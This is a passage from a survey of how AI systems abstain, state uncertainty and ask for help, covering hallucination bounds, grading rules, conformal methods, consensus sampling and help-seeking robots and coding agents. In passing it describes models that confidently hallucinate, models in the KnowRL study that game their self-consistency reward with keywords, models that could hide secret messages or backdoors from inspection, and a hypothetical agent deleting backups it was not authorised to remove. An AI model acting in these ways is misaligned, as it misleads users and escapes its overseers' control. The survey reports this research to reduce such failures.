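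*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. At each step it can abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower bound. An algorithm that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, an agent that acts cautiously on unfamiliar ones can bring its average regret to zero, although the bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions. The approach requires abstaining to be safe, which it may not be for a surgical robot halfway through an operation. If every input is far from all the others, the average regret cannot go to zero, because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would earn a positive reward.

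## Language models that decline to answer

A language model uses one set of weights to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over the possible next ones. It has no list of surviving hypotheses to compare and no record of a mentor's decisions to search. It also has no fixed set of labels, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. It can abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for a missing detail, or pointing out that the question rests on a false assumption.

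### Signals of confidence

Four signals can stand in for a version space or a posterior: token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and the network's internal activations.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it measures confidence in a wording rather than in a fact. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital is Paris" 25%. These are the same answer and total 95%, but no wording has more than 40%. Long answers also get low probabilities, because even a hundred tokens at 99% each have a product of about 37%. But a popular misconception may get a high probability because it is common in the training text.

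A user can also ask the model how confident it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding that, with the right prompt, such estimates become better calibrated as models get larger. It also cites several studies in which stated uncertainty performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of question. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on difficult exam questions. It sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. For example, if a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 50% right, the gap is 40 points. If it gives another 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the gap is zero, and the weighted average is 24 points. Most models scored well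 below the human averages on the group of tests that includes this one.

Even when the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is small, stated confidence may not help in deciding when to abstain. A model that is right on 40% of questions could state 40% every time and have no gap, but that figure would not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A system can sample several answers to the same question and abstain when they differ. Differences in wording don't matter if a person or a model judges whether the answers mean the same thing. But the samples all come from one model, so this method can't detect an error that the model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all agree on it 59% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct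 answer is 1, but in ten attempts the model always answered 2 or 3. A system that checks for agreement would abstain if its samples included both numbers, but would give the wrong answer if they were all 2s.

The last signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether an answer is right. A probe must be trained on labelled questions and may fail on questions unlike them. It also cannot detect a false belief if the activations look the same as those for a true one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain explicitly when it isn't.

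### Where confident errors come from

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, would arise even if the training text contained no errors. A model first learns to predict text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so it can't work out the ones it has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many never appeared. A model whose probabilities match the text will produce plausible dates for the birthdays it hasn't seen.

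Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*, prove a lower limit on the error rate for such facts. With probability at least 99%, it is at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

In this formula, *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of those examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 20% and δ is 0, the limit for birthdays is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

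The limit applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then train the model further, and could teach it to abstain when it would otherwise invent a date. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, although it accepts that some questions can never be answered.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

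Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

Suppose a test has 50 questions on which a model is 95% likely to be right and 50 on which it is 20% likely to be right. The model will average 57.5 correct answers if it answers everything and 47.5 if it abstains on the harder half, so developers who choose models by accuracy will prefer one that guesses.

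A penalty for errors can reverse this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. An answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the examiner sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

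| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.20 | −2.20 | Abstain |

On the 100-question test, the model that guesses now scores −70 on average, while the one that abstains on the difficult half scores 40.

Giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentives. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − *t* for abstaining. The proposal differs from earlier work by stating the scoring rule in the question, because the right threshold depends on the use. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a wrong capacity limit for a lift could kill someone. A model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given, and no single rate of guessing suits every penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that real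 users seldom specify a threshold, so a model that does well on such tests may still use the wrong threshold in ordinary use.

### Checking two answers against each other

The 2026 paper tested four reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. In the basic condition, each model answered once. In the other, it answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The paper reports scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1, and the difference between them is the share of questions answered wrongly. The table gives the results without and then with the check, with small rounding errors:

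| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It missed errors that appeared in both samples. On 14% of all questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer and then judged a second, independent answer to be consistent with it. These errors made up a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave. More samples would catch some of them, but not those that the model makes every time.

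The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would discourage developers from using it. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score.

The researchers also added the scoring rule to each question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so never answering would have scored higher. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although under the instructions a model gained by answering only if it was at least 75% confident.

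### Questions that have no answer

A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a language model how much to give. However much the model knows, it can't work out the dose, because the owner hasn't given the dog's weight. AbstentionBench collects more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details or rest on false premises. Others have answers that are unknown, depend on opinion, or may have changed since the model was trained. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions by deleting everything except the final question from ordinary exam problems.

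They tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A smaller language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention. It was right on 88% of a sample that people checked, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall.

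The best-known finding is that training for reasoning can make models less likely to abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from (DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B). Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on maths and science, which the reasoning training emphasised. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer.

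Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and worse at abstaining on one set of maths problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The chains of reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

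The 2026 experiment tested newer models than AbstentionBench, which ranked GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 highest on average among models from 2024 and early 2025. All four newer models reason before they answer, and all abstained more when the stakes were higher, so a model can have reasoning training and still adjust how often it abstains. The experiment does not show whether the 24% drop persists, because SimpleQA's questions have answers and the researchers did not test versions of the same models without reasoning training.

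### Training a model to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention through the training of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Training on example answers and on preferences between answers improved recall in most scenarios, though not for questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered recall. We would expect this from the argument about grading, since a model rewarded only for correct answers gives up any chance of reward when it abstains.

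Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained models on their own judgements of what they can do, without using any correct answers. In each cycle, the model does the following:

1. It writes 50 to 60 tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself, starting from a few checked examples.
2. For each task, it judges eight separate times whether the task is feasible.
3. It receives a reward equal to the share of the eight judgements that match the majority.

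If seven of the eight judgements are "feasible", the reward is 0.875. The lowest possible reward is 0.5, for an even split. The models soon learned to exploit this reward, for example by using keywords that made agreement likely. Kale and Dhami therefore filtered out tasks that contained certain words, resembled earlier tasks, or were too improbable as text according to the original model.

They trained two small models for 30 cycles and ran two tests. One measured whether a model's later judgement of a task matched its earlier one. The other measured the model's F1 score on 1,000 questions from an external dataset, SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right).

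| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after | F1 before | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

The paper's headline gains of 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1 are percentages of the starting values. The consistency test largely measures what the training rewarded, so the SelfAware results are better evidence, but they are modest. Labelling every question unanswerable would give an F1 score of 66.7% for that label. Kale and Dhami tested the trained models only against the originals, so it is unclear how their method compares with others.

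The larger weakness is that eight identical judgements earn the maximum reward whether they are right or wrong. The method can make a model's view of its limits more stable, but nothing in the reward makes that view more accurate.

A reward based on correct answers avoids this. The reward can be the scoring rule itself, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error. A model that is right 40% of the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would average −1.4 by answering, so training might lead it to abstain on every question. SelectiveNet needed a penalty for low coverage to prevent the same outcome.

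Another option is to have the model state a confidence *c* with each answer and to reward it with

*y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, and it is then *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The user can then set the threshold for abstaining after training. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, among proposals for having models communicate degrees of uncertainty.

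Both rewards need training questions with known answers, and a model that learns honest confidence on those may still be overconfident on others.

### Conformal abstention

A threshold set on held-out questions can provide a guarantee about the error rate, which training does not. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction also works for free text if someone can grade the answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, which Kirichenko and colleagues list among approaches that rely on agreement between samples.

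A simple version starts with 999 questions whose answers are known. The model answers each one, and each answer gets a confidence score, such as the share of the model's sampled answers that agree. The designer records 0 for each right answer and the confidence score for each wrong one, then sorts these numbers and takes the 950th smallest as the cut-off. The system then answers a new question only if its confidence is above the cut-off.

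It can then answer a new question wrongly only if that question's number is above the cut-off. By the ranking argument, this happens with probability at most 5% if the new question comes from the same distribution as the others. As with the X-rays, the 5% is a share of all questions, so the error rate among the questions it does answer can be higher.

A poor signal can also make the guarantee useless. With the two-sample check, GPT-5 gave consistent but wrong answers to 14% of SimpleQA questions. These answers all get the highest possible confidence score, so the 950th smallest number would probably equal that score. No answer can score higher, so the system would abstain on every question.

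### Consensus sampling

The methods described so far assume that someone can recognise a bad answer, at least on the held-out questions. But a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in a long program, so well that no inspection of the output could reliably find it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses such cases by comparing the probabilities that several models give to the same output.

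Their algorithm takes *k* models, the number *s* of them that the user assumes to be safe, and a limit of *R* rounds. It does not need to know which models are safe. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*.

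If no round produces an accepted output, the system abstains.

With three models, two of them assumed safe, an output always passes if all three give it a probability of 0.02. If two models give it 0.001 and the third gives it 0.298, it passes only 1% of the time, because the average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.001 and the overall average is 0.1. When *s* = 1 and *R* = 1, the system's probability of giving an output is the lowest that any model assigns to it. The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed follows the same rule, but it uses the leftover probability to query instead of abstaining.

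The limit on risk follows from multiplying two probabilities. In each round, the chance of generating a particular output is the average of the probabilities that all *k* models assign to it, and the chance of accepting it is the ratio in step 3. Their product is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over any *s* models, including the safest *s*. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and *R* rounds shows that the system's risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models. This holds however the other models behave, and it doesn't require defining "unsafe" in advance.

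The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models overlap. To calculate the overlap of two models, one takes the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and adds these up. If one model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and another gives 70% and 30%, the overlap is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. When more than half of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most (1 − overlap/*s*)^*R*. For three models, two of them safe, with an overlap of 0.2 and a risk of one in a million each:

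| Rounds | Chance of abstaining, at most | Risk, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 35% | 10 in a million |
| 44 | 1% | 44 in a million |

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that no other method has a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

Long text is the main difficulty. Suppose two safe models always mean the same thing but phrase it differently. For each sentence, one model uses the first of two phrasings 90% of the time, and the other uses it 10% of the time. Over 20 sentences, their overlap is below 1 in 27,000, and the system would nearly always abstain. The method works better for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other short, standard outputs.

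The risk limit is also useful only for rare harms. If the safe models give false answers 20% of the time, five rounds raise the limit to 100%, so the method offers little protection against ordinary factual errors. It also offers little protection against prompts that make every model misbehave, and users have found such prompts for current models. It protects better against backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* of the models.

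A single response can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of a secret, where *R* is the number of rounds, or 4 bits for 15 rounds. These bits add up over repeated use, so the bound would allow 17 such responses to leak the entire 67-bit card number that the researchers used in an experiment.

That experiment used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious card number in each of its images. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images in 30 attempts, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few attempts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The researchers also acknowledge that the test was easy. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source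 was conspicuous because it gave its own image a probability of 1.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less often. When no round produces an accepted output, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. A fair coin halves the number of abstentions, but the original proof doesn't bound the risk of the rejected candidates that the variant returns.

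## Robots and software agents that ask for help

The timing of a request for help matters for an agent that carries out a task in many steps, because its actions change its surroundings, whereas a language model that abstains from a factual question changes nothing. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Asking which one the person means helps only if the robot does it before switching the microwave on.

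An agent's errors change its later inputs. If a robot trained on demonstrations drifts slightly off course, it may reach a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to drift further. Each request for help also interrupts someone. A person who supervises several robots may prefer one long interruption to ten short ones, because switching between tasks takes time.

### A planner that asks which action to take

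Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a robot planner that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. At each step, it does the following:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores, which avoids comparing the probabilities of sentences of different lengths.
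3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

If the plastic bowl scores 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.30, a cut-off of 0.25 makes the robot ask which bowl to use. With a cut-off of 0.40, it heats the plastic one without asking.

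The cut-off comes from 400 example scenarios with known right answers, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. If the person always chooses correctly, the planner goes wrong only when the right option is missing from the set, so the conformal limit on how often that happens also limits how often the plan is wrong. Ren and colleagues calibrate more strictly than usual in case the calibration sample is unrepresentative by chance. With 400 scenarios, a designer has to aim for a success rate of about 89% to be 99% sure of getting at least 85%.

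Tasks with several steps need a further change. If each of ten sets misses the right action 5% of the time, the guarantee for the whole task could be as low as 50%. The steps are also not independent draws from one distribution, because each action affects the next situation. KnowNo treats a whole task as a single example and scores it by the lowest confidence the model gave the right action at any step. A task with confidences of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.3, and if the cut-off is no higher than this, the right action is in all three sets. The guarantee holds even though the robot influences later inputs, because as long as every choice so far has been right, the robot is in the same kind of situation as in the calibration examples, where every earlier action was also right.

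The researchers tested KnowNo on two physical robots, using Google's PaLM-2L language model. One robot sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target of 75% correct plans. The other followed ambiguous instructions in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passed a set level. They tuned that level to give the same share of correct plans in simulation.

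| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for plans, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses. The food-sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, although many of these requests were necessary because the experiment withheld some of the person's preferences.

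With a worse language model, the system asks for help more often rather than making more errors. A version of the kitchen test without the robot used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The system still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but the share of tasks on which it asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

Even a perfect language model would sometimes have to ask for help. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a robot cannot verify for itself what the user meant by an ambiguous instruction. Training can reduce the requests that arise only because the model spreads its confidence too widely. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the planner with an extra penalty. If the right action's score is above the cut-off, the penalty is the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong action also exceeds it. In the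 microwave example with a cut-off of 0.25, the penalty is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. If the right action's score is below the cut-off, there is almost no penalty, so the model learns to choose the right action before it learns to rule out alternatives.

Fine-tuning changes the scores, so the program recalculates the cut-off at intervals during training, and the designer calibrates again before use. The planner therefore has the same guarantee as KnowNo. Wang and colleagues report fewer requests for help than with ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier conformal training method. In their tests on physical robots, the planner also performed well on tasks unlike the calibration examples, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover such tasks.

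The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions later work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. The distinction matters because a user can easily say which bowl they meant but may be unable to help with a hard planning problem.

KnowNo asks for help choosing the next action, so its requests do not help if the bowl slips out of the gripper and the planner does not detect it. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) observes that robots cannot ask for help with failures they cannot recognise.

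### Handing over the controls

For physical skills, a supervisor can temporarily take over the controls instead of answering a question. In interactive imitation learning, a robot starts with human demonstrations, a person takes over when it gets into difficulty, and the robot then trains on the corrections. The corrections provide examples from the states the robot reaches when it drifts off course. In some versions, such as HG-DAgger, the person watches constantly and decides when to step in, while in others the robot decides when to hand over control.

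Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot hand over control when either of two scores is too high:

- **Novelty** is the amount by which several separately trained copies of the robot's policy disagree about the next action.
- **Risk** is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task from the current state, with later success counting for less.

The risk score is meant to flag moments that are familiar but delicate, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth. It reflects the number of steps left to the goal as well as the danger. If each step multiplies the value of success by 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a risk score of 0.63 even when success is certain.

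The user sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps, and the program sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed each one. Because either threshold can trigger a request, the total can be higher than the budget. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%. The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk score is below the median. This makes each hand-over longer but prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

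In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The last two columns give averages for successful training episodes:

| Method | Who decides on hand-overs | Success without help after training | Hand-overs | Human actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | Nobody | 24% | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24% | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48% | 1.46 | 13.2 |
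| HG-DAgger | Human | 57% | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73% | 0.88 | 43.6 |

Without either the novelty score or the risk score, ThriftyDAgger's success rate fell to 49%. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 20 trials when a human was available after training.

Whether ThriftyDAgger saves the supervisor's time depends on how much time each hand-over takes. If a hand-over takes as long as *L* steps of work, the burden per episode is *L* times the number of hand-overs, plus the number of human actions. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower than SafeDAgger's when *L* is above about 8, but lower than LazyDAgger's only when *L* is above about 52. The extra human actions may also explain some of ThriftyDAgger's success, because they gave it more corrections to learn from. Humans controlled the arm for about 42% of the steps in its successful training episodes, compared with 17%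 for HG-DAgger.

A user study gives better evidence about attention. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs. With LazyDAgger, the next best of the methods that let people play, the figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest hand-overs and human actions in this study.

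*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the method works only as well as the two learned estimates it depends on. Such estimates can be wrong in both directions. In a driving simulator example from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), an uncertainty score missed a safety violation and later triggered a request for help while the agent was driving correctly.

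The estimates also go out of date as the robot learns. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by using a separate model, trained on many tasks, to estimate from the video and the instruction how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The robot hands over control if this estimate drops sharply within a short window or fails to rise over a longer one. The program measures the trend by rank correlation, which is −1 if the estimate falls at every step, however small the fall. A drop from 0.52 to 0.49 may be meaningless, so the short window also requires a minimum drop.

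On each of four simulated tasks, the best setting of this trigger had a balanced accuracy of at least 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs on which the robot calls for help and the share of successful runs on which it does not. ThriftyDAgger and four other triggers were less accurate on all four tasks, even at their best settings. The researchers could also keep one setting while the robot's policy changed, and use it on four real tasks without further tuning.

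A robot that asks for help when its progress drops usually asks after something has already gone wrong. That is soon enough if it has dropped a block, which a person can pick up, but too late if it has dropped a flask of acid. Asking when progress drops is therefore a good way to collect corrections but a poor safeguard against irreversible errors.

### Asking after the mistake

A request for help can come too late even when the trigger measures uncertainty in advance. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where an agent that had learned to run right often jumped over it. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended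 one in training but not in use.

The agent could ask an expert, a second program trained on the test levels, which action to take. The researchers tried five triggers for asking, all based on the agent's probabilities for its next action, such as the highest probability or how evenly the probabilities were spread. All five helped, even when the agent made few requests. But the agent seldom asked when it met the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where it had expected the level to end, after it had already passed the coin.

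Two other triggers used a novelty detector, which scored either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. These did better, and the one that scored the internal representation did best. Yet asking at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the triggers based on action probabilities and roughly equalled the novelty detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many come early in the level.

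This advantage depends on having many chances to ask. An agent that asks on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in the 20 steps before it reaches the coin. If only one step mattered, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, the chance would be 10%.

To see how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels themselves to choose between the agent's action and the expert's. This would be impossible in most real uses, but it shows what is achievable. Both programs did far better than every other trigger, and better than the expert playing alone. The program given the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked for help near ledges, where the coin often was, and did not respond to the coin itself.

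Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation did not include the coin. Running right was enough in training, so the agent did not need to learn what the coin looked like. Plaut and colleagues' mentor theorems assume that the agent can measure how much a new case differs from earlier ones. An agent whose representation omits the coin cannot do this, whatever threshold its designer sets.

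In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, an overlapping team (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, testing 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent had mastered its training tasks alone and had access to the expert only in the changed test environment. At every step, it could hand control to the expert or take it back.

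For each step the expert took, the researchers deducted a chosen fraction of the expert's average reward per step. For example, an expert that earns 10 points in 50 steps averages 0.2 points per step. With a fraction of one half, each step of help deducts 0.1 points, so 20 steps deduct 2 points. The researchers varied the fraction from low to high and compared the methods' performance across that range.

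To set thresholds without seeing the test environment, they staged a rehearsal on the training tasks. They trained a weaker agent on only a few of those tasks and had the original agent play the expert. The results differed a good deal from one environment to another:

- Even the most successful methods came first in only three of the 19 environments, and random asking beat more elaborate triggers in several.
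- Confidence scores did significantly better than the novelty detector in ten environments, whereas in CoinRun the earlier study had found the novelty detector slightly better.
- A strategy trained in the test environment, with access to the expert, did substantially better than the ordinary methods in ten environments.

When the researchers chose the thresholds by actual test performance instead of the rehearsal, most results hardly improved, so poorly chosen thresholds were seldom the problem. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding when to yield. The strategies trained in the test environment usually did better if they saw the raw observations, which agrees with the finding about the missing coin. All the experts were programs, so the study does not show how the comparison would change if the expert were a tired or distracted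 person.

### Language-model agents that look things up or ask

An agent built on a language model can consult a store of knowledge before it interrupts a person. Many such agents receive extra knowledge at every step, whether they need it or not. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, propose a method called KnowSelf that teaches an agent to request it only for some steps. They take tasks with known solutions and sort each step by what the untrained agent does:

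1. If its first action matches the known solution, the step needs no help.
2. If the first action is wrong but a second attempt is right, the step needs reflection.
3. If both attempts are wrong, the step needs knowledge.

The agent then trains on examples with these labels and learns to produce a marker when it should reflect or look something up. The table compares KnowSelf with two other methods, all using Llama 3.1 8B. ALFWorld tests agents on simulated household tasks, and WebShop tests them on online shopping tasks.

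| Method | Actions with added knowledge | ALFWorld score | WebShop score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETO | 0% | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| KnowAgent | 100% | 75.4 | 61.8 |
| KnowSelf | 15–17% | 84.3 | 67.1 |

Adding knowledge everywhere gave worse results than adding none, so selective requests can improve performance as well as save effort. But some of KnowSelf's gain may come from its second attempts. The third label records only that the agent failed twice, not that the retrieved knowledge would have helped. An action that differs from the known solution may also still be good. The method does not teach an agent to ask a person for something that no database contains, such as which of two shirts the user would prefer.

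Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic takes the agent's more frequent requests on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features that encourage planning may also affect the figures. The number of requests is not enough to show that the agent recognizes its uncertainty, because an agent that asked at random would also ask more often on complex tasks if those tasks took more steps. Experiments in CoinRun also show that an agent can ask often and still fail to ask when it needs help.

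### Uncertainty and permission

Confidence and novelty scores reflect an agent's doubt about what to do, but they don't measure whether it has permission. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a server's disk is full. The agent finds a folder of old backups and knows which command would delete them. The task is familiar and the agent's confidence is close to 100%, so neither score triggers a request for help. The agent should still ask before deleting the backups, because the developer wanted an explanation and the backups may belong to someone else.

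If a designer labels every unauthorised action as wrong in the calibration data, a conformal planner with an 85% target may still take unauthorised actions in up to 15% of tasks. Permission can also change without any visible change in the situation, as when a manager withdraws a contractor's access overnight, so the calibration data may no longer reflect what is allowed.

Developers often use fixed rules outside the model to make agents get permission before acting. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists requests for clarification separately from requests for permission. The agent asks for clarification as needed, but it needs approval to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, however confident it is. An automatic mode lets users waive these approvals.

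Both kinds of request appear in Anthropic's data on why Claude Code stops. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. In another 12% it lacked credentials or access, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Claude assigned these categories, so the figures are approximate.

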